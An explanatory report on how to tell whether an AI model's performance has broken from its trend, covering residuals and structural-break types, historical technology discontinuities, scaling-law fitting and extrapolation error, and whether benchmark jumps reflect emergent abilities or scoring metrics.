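# When an AI model performs above the trend: detecting a break and telling architecture from scale

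## What it means for a model to be above the trend

When researchers plot the performance of successive AI models against the computing power used to train them, or against their release dates, the points tend to lie near a rising line. Extending the line gives a rough expectation for the next model. Occasionally a model scores well above the line. The first question is whether it has left the trend or its score lies within the usual scatter. If it has left the trend, the second question is whether the cause is a larger training run, a new network architecture, or something else. The order matters because a researcher who starts with the cause may end up explaining random variation.

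### What goes into a model and how researchers measure it

The models in this report are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple connected units. During training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, whenever the network makes a mistake. A network's *architecture* is the set of operations it applies and the way they are connected. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most leading models share one architecture, the transformer, which has an "attention" mechanism for picking out the parts of the input that matter most. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems.

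*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites estimates by the research institute Epoch AI of 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-2 and 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, roughly ten thousand times as much. *Scale* means training compute and the two things that mostly determine it, the number of weights and the amount of data. The *training recipe* is everything about training other than architecture and scale, including which data the developer selects, how the algorithm adjusts the weights, and what happens in post-training.

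The most basic measure of a model's performance is *loss*, its average error in predicting the next piece of text. Loss falls so smoothly as scale grows that researchers fit formulas to it, called scaling laws. In 2024 the newsletter AI Snake Oil objected that people often read these laws as forecasts of usefulness, when they predict only loss, which hardly matters to users. A *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred science questions, comes closer to measuring what people want from a model. Broader measures include the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, and the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete.

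### A trend over compute and a trend over time

A *trend over compute* relates performance to training compute, while a *trend over time* relates it to release date. A model can be above one and exactly on the other, though people often speak of "the trend" as if there were only one.

In this invented example, models have gained 10 points on a scale with no upper limit for every tenfold increase in training compute. Developers have used ten times more compute in their largest training runs every two years, so the best score has risen by 5 points a year. Models A, B and C define both trends, score against compute and score against date. In January 2026, two rival companies release models D and E.

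| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Score | Expected from compute | Expected from date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2021 | 10²³ | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| B | January 2023 | 10²⁴ | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| C | January 2025 | 10²⁵ | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| D | January 2026 | 10²⁶ | 70 | 70 | 65 |
| E | January 2026 | 10²⁵ | 65 | 60 | 65 |

D is 5 points above the trend over time but exactly on the trend over compute. Its developer did a larger training run earlier than the trend would predict and got the score that much compute normally produces. E's score is unremarkable for its date, but it beats C by 5 points on the same compute, so its developer must have found better methods than C's, unless the score is a fluke. D is more likely to make the news, but E is more relevant to a researcher interested in architecture.

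Real trends are less tidy because methods keep improving. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a central estimate that better algorithms make training about three times as efficient each year. On the invented scale, a threefold gain in efficiency adds 4.8 points, so E's lead over the year-old C would be about one ordinary year of algorithmic progress. A trend over time already includes that steady improvement, but a trend over compute fitted to older models does not, so an average new model will tend to sit above it.

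Either line is an extrapolation, and it can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the new model. AI Snake Oil gave the examples of processor clock speeds in the 2000s and aircraft speeds in the 1970s, which stopped rising without any warning in the earlier data. (The same post suggested that language models might already have reached that point. They had not.)

### Outlier, level shift or slope change

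Suppose a sixth model, F, comes out in January 2027. Its developer used 10²⁶ FLOP, so both lines give an expected score of 70, but it scores 76. The *residual* is the gap between the measured score and the expected one, here 6 points.

What F means for the future depends on which of three patterns it belongs to. F may be an *outlier*, one model off the trend, after which later models return to it. It may mark a *level shift*, a one-time jump after which progress continues at the old rate from a higher level. Or it may be the start of a *slope change*, a lasting change in the rate of progress. The forecasts for later models soon diverge:

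| | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend | 70 | 75 | 80 |
| F was an outlier | 76 | 75 | 80 |
| F began a level shift | 76 | 81 | 86 |
| F began a slope change | 76 | 87 | 98 |

In January 2027 the last three rows hold the same number, so no statistical technique can tell the three cases apart at that point. The University of New Mexico's *Regression models*, a set of lecture slides on forecasting, gives the variable that an analyst adds to a fitted trend in each case. For an outlier, the variable equals 1 at that one observation and 0 everywhere else. For a step, it is 0 before the break and 1 from then on. For a change of slope, it is 0 before the break and then 1, 2, 3 and so on. All three variables equal 1 at the first observation after the break, so the three regressions fit equally well and give the same estimate, 6 points.

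Chen and Liu (1993), in *Joint Estimation of Model Parameters and Outlier Effects in Time Series*, derived the same result for a more general class of statistical models. They considered one-off outliers, level shifts, temporary changes that fade gradually, and a fourth type whose effect depends on the dynamics of the series. At the last observation, the estimated size of each effect equals the last residual, so the data cannot show which type has occurred. They did not consider slope changes, but the regression variables extend the argument to slope changes too.

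Later models settle whether the trend has broken, but scores are noisy, so one more model may not be enough. Health researchers face the same problem when a policy changes partway through a series of monthly figures. *Evaluating the impact of the National Health Insurance Fund oncology benefits package*, a study of cancer care in Nairobi, cites one recommended minimum of three observations on each side of the suspected break and another of fifty observations in total. Three on each side is feasible for AI models, but fifty in total rarely is if only record-setting models count.

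A record cannot fall, so on a chart of records the line stays flat after an outlier until ordinary progress catches up. In the example, the model that scores 75 in January 2028 would not appear on such a chart, and a reader might mistake the flat stretch for a slowdown.

### Three units for the size of a gap

F's lead is 6 points on the scale. Points are the simplest way to state the lead, but they mean little to someone who does not know the scale. Equal gains in points may also be very different achievements, such as a gain from 50 to 56 and a gain from 93 to 99 on a test marked out of 100.

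Dividing a model's lead over the trend by the earlier rate of progress gives the lead in years. At 5 points a year, F's 6-point lead is 1.2 years of progress, so F arrived a little over fourteen months early.

The remaining unit is a multiple of training compute. If the old methods gain *b* points per tenfold increase in compute, a residual of *g* points corresponds to a factor of 10^(*g*/*b*). For F this is 10^(6/10), or about 4, so a developer using the old methods would have needed about four times as much compute to reach 76. Researchers call this factor the *compute-equivalent gain*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates algorithmic progress both as a fall in the compute needed for a fixed capability and as a rise in capability for a fixed amount of compute.

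F's three figures describe the same gap only because both lines happened to give 70. The figures don't agree for D and E. D is a year early but has a compute-equivalent gain of 1, meaning none. E is zero years early but has a gain of 10^(5/10), or about 3.2. Anyone who claims that a model is "a year ahead" or "worth three times the compute" therefore needs to specify the trend they used.

Compute multiples also make it possible to combine progress from different sources. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* does this for the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. It multiplies the ten-thousandfold increase in actual compute by a factor of about 80, from four years of algorithmic progress at three times a year, to get an increase in "effective compute" of about 800,000 times. This calculation assumes that better algorithms are worth the same multiple at every scale, which is convenient but may be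 false.

### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts, a research group, wanted to know whether AI was likely to advance in sudden leaps. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would suggest, and measures its size in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose that a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and that a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units since the previous data point is worth 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

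The result depends heavily on the earlier rate. If the measure had been rising by 20 units a year, the same jump to 800 would have been a discontinuity of only 5 years, below the 10-year threshold AI Impacts set for counting one. AI Impacts called a jump of 100 years or more "large". It marked a jump as "robust" when a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it.

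The cases were not a random sample. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how the group gathered around ninety suggestions from questions on Facebook and Quora, a bounty on its website, and image searches for abrupt-looking graphs, then pursued those for which it could find data. Its researchers were looking for jumps, and they wrote that the collection was likely to be heavily skewed towards large ones. They examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

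| | 10 years or more | 100 years or more | Robust, 10 years or more | Robust, 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps found | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one (of 38) | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

The 14 jumps in the last column come from ten events. One was the first nuclear weapons, which were about seven thousand years ahead of the trend in energy per weight of explosive. Because of how AI Impacts chose its trends, the share with a large, robust jump (12 of 38) is best read as a loose upper limit for technology in general. On average, only 1.4% of new points in a trend were large, robust jumps.

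Past technologies include both outliers and changes in slope, which a single data point cannot distinguish. The steamship *Great Eastern* of the 1850s weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that some forty years passed before anyone built a larger one, which makes it an outlier. How far ahead of the trend it was depends on the curve used. It was around 400 years early against exponential growth in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years early against a hyperbola, which matched the growth of the Royal Navy's ships better. Superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance when cold enough, show a change in slope. In 1987 a new ceramic beat the temperature record by 140 years' worth of progress, and the pace then rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year.

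Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She took this as a sign that a jump makes further fast progress more likely, but warned that it was a quick observation that needed checking. Her caution seems right, because the 38 trends contained 88 jumps, and her count does not give the share of those that led to a faster rate. AI Impacts generally began a new, steeper trend only at the third point.

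The study offers little direct evidence about AI. Two of its trends concerned AI, and neither had a jump of ten years. One of them, on image recognition, was based on two years of earlier competition results. Ten years is also a very coarse threshold for this field, longer than the time since GPT-2 appeared in 2019. A language model two years ahead of its trend would be startling, but it would still fall far short of the jumps AI Impacts set out to count.

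The other AI trend is in computer chess. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs by playing them against one another on standard hardware. Its best rating rose very regularly from 1984 to 2018, except in 2008, when it jumped by four years' worth of progress. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* quotes an analysis of the jump from a 2013 report by Grace. In 2008 the association moved some programs to a much faster computer, and at the same moment a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Two other rating lists also recorded huge jumps at about that time, though their hardware had not changed. The average program on the Swedish list gained 120 points, roughly the amount by which the Swedish jump exceeded the others. So the hardware and the new program each produced a large part of the jump.

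Grace could separate the two causes only because someone else had kept the hardware fixed. More generally, the Nairobi study states that an analysis of a break in a series is valid only if the event under study is the only thing that changed at that time. New AI models rarely meet this condition, because a developer who trains a larger model has usually changed the data, architecture and post-training too.

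## Predicting a model's loss from smaller training runs

A developer can avoid much of this confounding by training a series of small models with the same architecture and training recipe, fitting a curve to their losses as a function of compute, and extending the curve to the scale of the planned model. The residual is the difference between the large model's actual loss and this forecast. Loss suits this method better than benchmark scores, which can jump.

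### The formula and the straight line

Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2.03 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13%. The most widely used scaling law for loss is

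L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here *N* is the number of weights, also called parameters, and *D* is the number of tokens the model trains on. *E* is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from finite data. *A*, *B*, α and β are positive constants that the researcher estimates along with *E*. The part of the loss above the floor, L − E, is the *reducible loss*.

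Training compute *C* is roughly 6ND operations, so on a fixed budget a larger model gets fewer tokens. The best split is the point where moving compute from one to the other no longer helps, which happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Substituting D = C/(6N) and solving shows that the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). Both terms of the reducible loss then shrink at the same rate:

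L − E = K · C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α+β)

and *K* is a constant. Taking logarithms gives log(L − E) = log K − γ log C. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope −γ, and γ is the scaling exponent. The line is straight only if the researcher subtracts E first, and it applies only to models with close to the best split between weights and data.

### Fitting the curve

*Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) describes the standard way to estimate the five constants. For each training run, the researcher takes the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses and applies a Huber penalty to it. The penalty grows with the square of small differences but only in proportion to large ones, so a single failed run cannot dominate the fit. An optimisation program then looks for the constants that minimise the total penalty. The program can get stuck in a poor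 solution, so the researcher starts it from a grid of 4,500 combinations of values and keeps the best result.

The choice of training runs matters as much as the optimiser. Many researchers train every small model with the same number of tokens per weight. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) shows that this makes the formula's constants very hard to estimate. If D = kN in every run and α and β are nearly equal, as they usually are, the formula reduces to approximately E + (A + B/k^β)/N^α. Researchers can then estimate the sum in brackets but not A and B/k^β separately, so they have little basis for forecasting the loss of a model with a different ratio of tokens to weights.

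A good fit to the small runs is weak evidence that the curve will extend. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends withholding some compute budgets from the fit, or training a larger model afterwards, and checking the curve's predictions against those results. *Predict before you train* (2026) did this for models of particle collisions. It fitted the law to 136 combinations of compute budget and model size, then predicted the losses of five models trained afterwards. The average error was 0.26% and the largest was 0.66%.

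### Why Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreed

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that the loss of language models falls predictably as scale increases over many orders of magnitude. They also concluded that developers should spend most of any extra compute on larger models, which influenced the size of GPT-3. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that weights and data should grow at the same rate. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with about 70 billion weights that outperformed larger models trained with similar compute. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 described a forecast made soon after the training run began. The company fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss.

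Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams both studied transformers but reached different estimates of *a*, the exponent in N ∝ C^a, where N is the best model size for a compute budget C. Kaplan's team estimated 0.88, or 0.73 after correcting for batch size (the number of tokens the model processes between weight updates), and Hoffmann's team estimated 0.50. With ten times as much compute, an exponent of 0.73 implies a model 5.4 times as large trained on 1.9 times as much data, while 0.50 implies increasing both by a factor of 3.2.

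Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, found the causes by reproducing Kaplan's result and then correcting one choice at a time. They analysed over 900 training runs, with models of 5 million to 901 million weights. On one of their two datasets, the exponent changed as follows:

| Method | Exponent *a* |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's approach, reproduced | 0.84 |
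| Also count the compute of the final layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Also fit the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimiser for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

The final layer turns the network's output into probabilities for the next token. Leaving it out understated the size of the larger models by about 10% and of the smallest by about 90%. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, and it gradually rises during a warm-up period at the start of training. Kaplan's team used the same long warm-up for every model, so small models needed extra tokens to get through it. This inflated the estimate of the best amount of data for small compute budgets, which made the need for data seem to grow slowly as budgets increased. The fixed batch size was also too large for small models, whose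 weights were adjusted only a few hundred times.

Hoffmann's team had blamed the learning-rate schedule. Porian and colleagues found that it explained little of the gap, and they reached an exponent of 0.50 without lowering the learning rate during training. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) emphasises a related counting problem. Kaplan's team left out the embedding weights, which turn tokens into numbers and make up a large share of a small model. When Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla study using Kaplan's counting method and small scale, they got exponents close to Kaplan's.

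These mistakes mostly distorted the small models, and a distortion that shrinks with scale changes the slope of the fitted line. Loss forecasts have the same problem. Porian and colleagues found that better warm-up and tuning lowered the loss considerably at small scales but only slightly at large ones. If the small models are carelessly trained and the curve's floor is fixed, the curve is therefore too steep and the loss it predicts is too low, so a well-trained large model may appear to fall short.

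### The Chinchilla refit

A fitted curve can be wrong even when the data are good. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to repeat one of the three methods in Hoffmann's paper, which fits the five-constant formula directly. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 245 runs from the positions and colours of the points in a published chart. They excluded five unusual runs that had very little data for their model size and fitted the formula to the rest.

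| Constant | Hoffmann's fit | Refit (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 (124.6) |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.4 (1293.2) |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) |

Hoffmann's team had averaged the penalty over the runs instead of adding it up. The resulting numbers were so small that the optimiser stopped too early, as one of the team's lead researchers later confirmed. The same fault produced an implausibly narrow confidence interval for the exponent *a*, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a model trained on 100 billion tokens.

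The original constants implied about 70 tokens per weight for the best training run. The refit gives about 20, which agrees with Hoffmann's other two methods and with the ratio the team used for Chinchilla, so the paper's central advice still holds.

The forecasts of loss changed more. For a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, roughly the same as Chinchilla, the predicted loss is 1.921 with the original constants and 1.974 with the refitted ones. On the refitted curve, lowering the loss from 1.974 to 1.921 takes about ten times more compute. A researcher who relied on the original constants could conclude that an ordinary model had performed far below the trend.

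The answer also depends on which runs go into the fit. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) used 245 Chinchilla runs to estimate how the best model size grows with compute. The full sample gave an exponent of 0.48. Excluding the 24 models with more than 4 billion weights raised it to 0.67, not far from Kaplan's adjusted figure. Trimming the remaining sample then lowered it to 0.56.

### A hundredfold extrapolation

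Suppose the refitted constants are exactly right, so that γ is 0.178. A developer's small runs range from 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOP, with losses from 2.927 down to 2.306, and the planned model will use 10²³ FLOP. That is 100 times the compute of the largest small run, so the reducible loss is multiplied by 100^(−0.178), or 0.44, and falls from about 0.49 to 0.215. Adding the irreducible loss of 1.817 gives a forecast of 2.032.

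The developer has to estimate the constants, though, and the next table shows what happens if the estimates are slightly wrong. In the rows where E is wrong, the developer has refitted the exponent so that the curve still passes through the losses at 10¹⁹ and 10²¹ FLOP.

| Fitted curve | Exponent | Predicted loss at 10²³ FLOP | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.178 | 2.032 | 0 |
| Exponent too low by 0.01 | 0.168 | 2.042 | +0.010 |
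| Exponent too high by 0.01 | 0.188 | 2.022 | −0.010 |
| E too low by 0.03 | 0.171 | 2.023 | −0.009 |
| E too high by 0.03 | 0.186 | 2.042 | +0.010 |
| No E at all | 0.052 | 1.816 | −0.216 |

An error of 0.03 in the irreducible loss, E, is one standard error in the Chinchilla refit. It is very hard to detect in the small runs, because the wrong curve differs from the right one by less than 0.003 in the middle of the fitted range. An error in the exponent changes the predicted loss by roughly the predicted reducible loss times the error in the exponent times the natural logarithm of the extrapolation factor. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes this pattern, in which uncertainty about the exponent matters more as the logarithmic distance from the small runs increases.

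A forecast error of 0.010 matters because loss falls slowly at this scale. Doubling the large model's compute would lower its loss by only 0.025. If the developer has overestimated E by 0.03, an ordinary model's loss will be 0.010 below the forecast, and the model will seem to have a compute-equivalent gain of 1.3. After a 10,000-fold extrapolation, the same error in E would look like a gain of about 3, because the curve is even flatter there.

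The last row of the table shows a false break of the opposite kind. A developer who fits a straight line to the logarithm of the loss without first subtracting a floor gets a forecast of 1.816. That is slightly below E, so no amount of compute could achieve it. The large model's loss would be 0.216 above the forecast, and scaling would appear to have stopped working even though nothing had changed.

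A false break can also come from comparing models that split their compute differently between size and data. Developers often train a small model on far more data than the best split calls for, because a small model is cheaper to run. A model with 8 billion weights trained on 2.1 trillion tokens also uses 10²³ FLOP, but its loss under the refitted formula is 0.023 higher than that of the best split. It looks like a failure against the straight line, but a forecast from the full formula, using the model's actual N and D, would be correct.

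### When the line itself bends

All of this assumes that one power law holds from the smallest run to the largest. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that allows the slope to change. With one bend it is

y = a + b · x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

where *y* is the measure of performance, *x* is the quantity being scaled, such as compute or data, and *a* is the limit that *y* approaches. The constant *b* sets the height of the curve and *c₀* its initial slope. The bend is at x = d, *c₁* is the change in slope, and *f* sets how gradual the bend is, with small values making it sharp. When *x* is far below *d*, the last factor is almost exactly 1 and the formula is an ordinary power law. Far above *d*, the slope on logarithmic axes is −(c₀ + c₁). More bends just mean more factors of the same kind.

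The formula also shows why nobody can foresee a sharp bend from runs well below it. If c₁ = 0.2 and f = 0.1, the last factor differs from 1 by about 2 parts in 100,000 at half the scale of the bend, which is far too little to measure. At ten times the scale of the bend, the reducible loss is 37% below the old line. The small runs are therefore equally consistent with a bend at twice the scale of the largest run, a bend at a hundred times that scale, or no bend at all.

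Caballero and colleagues demonstrated this with a small transformer that learned to add four-digit numbers. Its performance began to improve much faster at about 415 training examples. They could predict the rest of the curve only if the fit included runs with at least 720 examples. Noise was only part of the reason, because even in a noise-free simulation they needed runs with at least 415 examples, almost exactly where the bend was.

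A large model can depart from the line fitted to small models even when it shares their architecture and training recipe. To show that the line bends, a developer has to train more models of the same kind on both sides of the suspected bend. Fitting a bent curve afterwards proves little, because the formula can match any smooth curve if it has enough segments. Caballero and colleagues recommend withholding the largest available runs and choosing the number of bends that best predicts them.

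The bent power law gave the best extrapolations on 69% of image tasks and 75% of language tasks, against 14% and 10% for the next-best formulas. Most of these tasks measured something other than a language model's loss. On the five loss curves for language models, the ordinary power law with a floor was accurate to within 0.2%, and the bent version was only slightly better on most of them. Bends seem to matter less for predicting loss than for predicting performance on particular tasks, at least within the range tested.

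### How reliable the forecasts are now

*(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling laws and found that many left out details needed to reproduce their conclusions. Its experiments showed that reasonable-looking choices about the training runs and how to fit the scaling law could change the result.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that the most important of these choices is how thoroughly the researcher tunes the small models. Tuning means trying different combinations of settings such as the learning rate and batch size. They fitted laws to models with 4 million to 34 million weights and tested the laws on a model with 268 million. With 4 or 16 combinations per model size, they found no usable law. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models need the most searching because fewer combinations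 work well for them. In random trials, 7.9% of combinations came close to the best result at 4 million weights, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

Lourie and colleagues also tried six ways of counting weights and got a reasonable law from each. This probably doesn't contradict the work on Kaplan's error. Loss hardly changes near the best split between weights and data, so a method can predict loss well even if it gets the split wrong.

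The well-tuned scaling laws extrapolated successfully over about one order of magnitude. Beyond that, estimates from different samples of 128 runs diverged, mainly because their values of E, the loss floor, differed. If two curves are extrapolated far enough, comparing them therefore amounts to comparing their floors, which are poorly known.

Delphi, a set of openly released models from the research group Marin, is the most encouraging counterexample. The group published its forecast of the largest model's loss before training that model, which had 25 billion weights and used 10²³ FLOP. According to Marin Community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the description of one of the smaller models, the forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss, although it was based on runs that used about 300 times less compute.

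The Delphi team's forecasts were more accurate than those from the standard formula alone. *Meta Models* (2026) compared forecasting methods on seven large Delphi runs of 10²¹ to 10²³ FLOP. The team's forecasts were off by 0.018 on average, while a plain Chinchilla formula fitted to the smaller runs was off by 0.149, about eight times as much. The paper's own method, which trains a separate model to predict the Chinchilla fit's errors, reduced the average error to 0.009, but its error on the largest run was 0.032.

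Mlodozeniec and Frei's results are a reason for caution even when a forecast succeeds, because curves that fit the same small runs can make very different predictions. They took four published sets of training runs, including Delphi's, and searched for other curves that fitted at least as well as the one from the standard procedure. They extended these curves to 300 times the largest compute in each set. For the same target loss, the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute required. A careful forecaster may have good reasons to reject these extremes, but can't reject them for fitting the small runs poorly.

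Results elsewhere vary with the design of the experiment. *InfoLaw* (2026), which adds data quality and repetition to the formula, predicted the losses of models with up to 7 billion weights with an average error of 0.15% and a maximum of 0.96%. *Skaling* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on several collections of runs. The formula's errors were under 1% inside the fitted range. On two of the collections, they rose to 2.5% and 5% far outside that range, and to 10–15% when the fit used only a sparse selection of runs. The paper's modified formula reduced the error on one sparse selection from 9.8% to 1.6%.

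### How large a residual must be

The significance of a residual depends on how wrong the forecast could have been. In the worked example, one standard error in E moved the forecast by about 0.01. A common rule of thumb allows two standard errors, which gives 0.02, or 1% of the loss. The largest errors in the more successful tests of 2026 were also a little under 1%. After a hundredfold extrapolation, a residual below 1% is therefore weak evidence of anything, even when the developer has tuned the small models well and kept the recipe fixed.

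The table gives the compute-equivalent gain for residuals of different sizes in the worked example.

| Residual, as a share of the loss | Fall in loss | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.004 | 1.1 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 1.7 |
| 2.5% | 0.05 | 4.5 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 36 |

A new method that saved 30% of the compute would change the loss too little to detect, given the uncertainty of such a forecast. A threefold gain in efficiency, about a typical year of algorithmic progress, would lower the loss by 0.038, or 1.9%. That drop should be detectable with a forecast as good as the best recent ones, but it would not be with a Chinchilla fit that has an error of 2.5% or 5%.

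A developer can replace the 1% with the error measured on their own runs. They fit the curve without the largest of their small runs, then use it to predict those runs, extrapolating as far as the data allow. If the small runs scatter randomly around the curve and only the new model is far below it, the new model is probably different. If the residuals already drift in one direction as the small models grow, the curve has the wrong shape, and the new model's residual is likely to be a continuation of that drift.

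## Why a benchmark score can jump while loss stays on trend

Most people outside the company that trained a model see its benchmark scores but not its loss. A score can jump above its trend even when the loss exactly matches the value predicted from small training runs.

Researchers usually forecast a benchmark score in two steps. They predict loss from compute with a fitted scaling law, then predict the score from that loss with a second curve, fitted to models for which they know both. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this for its Llama 3 models. Meta related training compute to the loss on a benchmark's correct answers, then used an S-shaped curve to predict accuracy from that loss.

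Among models trained on similar data, the relationship between loss and benchmark score is very consistent. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared models with 14 million to 600 million weights, some trained on the same text several times and others on paraphrases of it. On each benchmark, all the runs fell on a single curve relating loss to score. Lourie and colleagues cite research that found the same consistency across different architectures when the pre-training data was the same.

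Plotting benchmark score against loss helps separate the causes of a jump. If a larger training run or a new architecture raises the score only by lowering the loss, the model stays on the curve that earlier models followed. A model far above that curve probably scores higher for another reason, such as its data, its post-training or the test conditions.

### An answer that needs ten correct steps

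A consistent curve can still be very steep. Suppose a task takes ten steps, a model has the same chance of getting each one right, and the benchmark gives credit only if all ten are correct. The success rate is then the per-step accuracy raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per step | Average steps correct, out of 10 | Answers with all 10 correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 11% |
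| 0.90 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |

Between the top row and the bottom one, the number of correct steps rises by about a third and the score rises twentyfold.

If the loss per step is *L*, the step accuracy is e^(−L) and the score is e^(−10L). In the next table, *L* follows an exact power law, halving with every tenfold increase in compute.

| Training compute | Loss per step | Accuracy per step | Score |
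|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 10× | 0.347 | 0.71 | 3% |
| 100× | 0.173 | 0.84 | 18% |
| 1,000× | 0.087 | 0.92 | 42% |
| 10,000× | 0.043 | 0.96 | 65% |
| 100,000× | 0.022 | 0.98 | 81% |

Extending a straight line through the scores of the two smallest models gives a prediction of 6% for the next model. That model scores 18%, a residual of 12 points, although its loss is exactly on trend and only the compute has changed.

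The steepness also distorts how large real improvements appear. A new method with a compute-equivalent gain of 3 would add 0.6 points to the smallest model's score, 12 points to the score of 42%, and 5 points to the score of 81%. In this example, the analyst can avoid the distortion by measuring residuals on the negative logarithm of the score, which is ten times the loss per step and so also follows a power law.

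### The claim that abilities emerge

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. By this definition, extrapolating from the smaller models could not predict such an ability. The researchers plotted published scores for five families of language models against training compute. On eight tasks, scores stayed close to chance over a wide range of compute and then rose well above chance.

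On arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored almost zero until training compute reached 2 × 10²² FLOP, and Google's LaMDA models did so until 10²³ FLOP. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did much better.

Some of this sharpness comes from having so few models to compare. The two largest Chinchilla models in the comparison used 8.5 × 10²¹ and 5.6 × 10²³ FLOP, a 66-fold difference with no model in between. A gradual rise across that gap would have looked the same as a sudden one.

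Wei and colleagues also describe a case in which researchers suspected that architecture was limiting performance, but more scale was enough to improve it. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the architecture or training objective might be the cause, and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change, using 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about eight times as much compute as GPT-3.

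But factors other than scale also matter. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models scored near chance, while a version of PaLM with fewer weights and less training compute scored above chance. Wei and colleagues suggested better data and differences in architecture as possible reasons, but nobody had run experiments to separate their effects.

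### The reply that the metric makes the jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. It uses the same mathematical argument as the ten-step example, with the tokens of an answer in place of steps. The paper adds that a small test can hide weak performance. A model with a step accuracy of 0.5 succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, so it would score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten.

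"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of metric can produce a jump, using four GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. When the whole answer had to be correct, performance jumped at the largest model. When the same outputs were scored by edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to change to correct the answer, performance improved smoothly with size. With many more test questions, every model scored above chance even on the strict metric.

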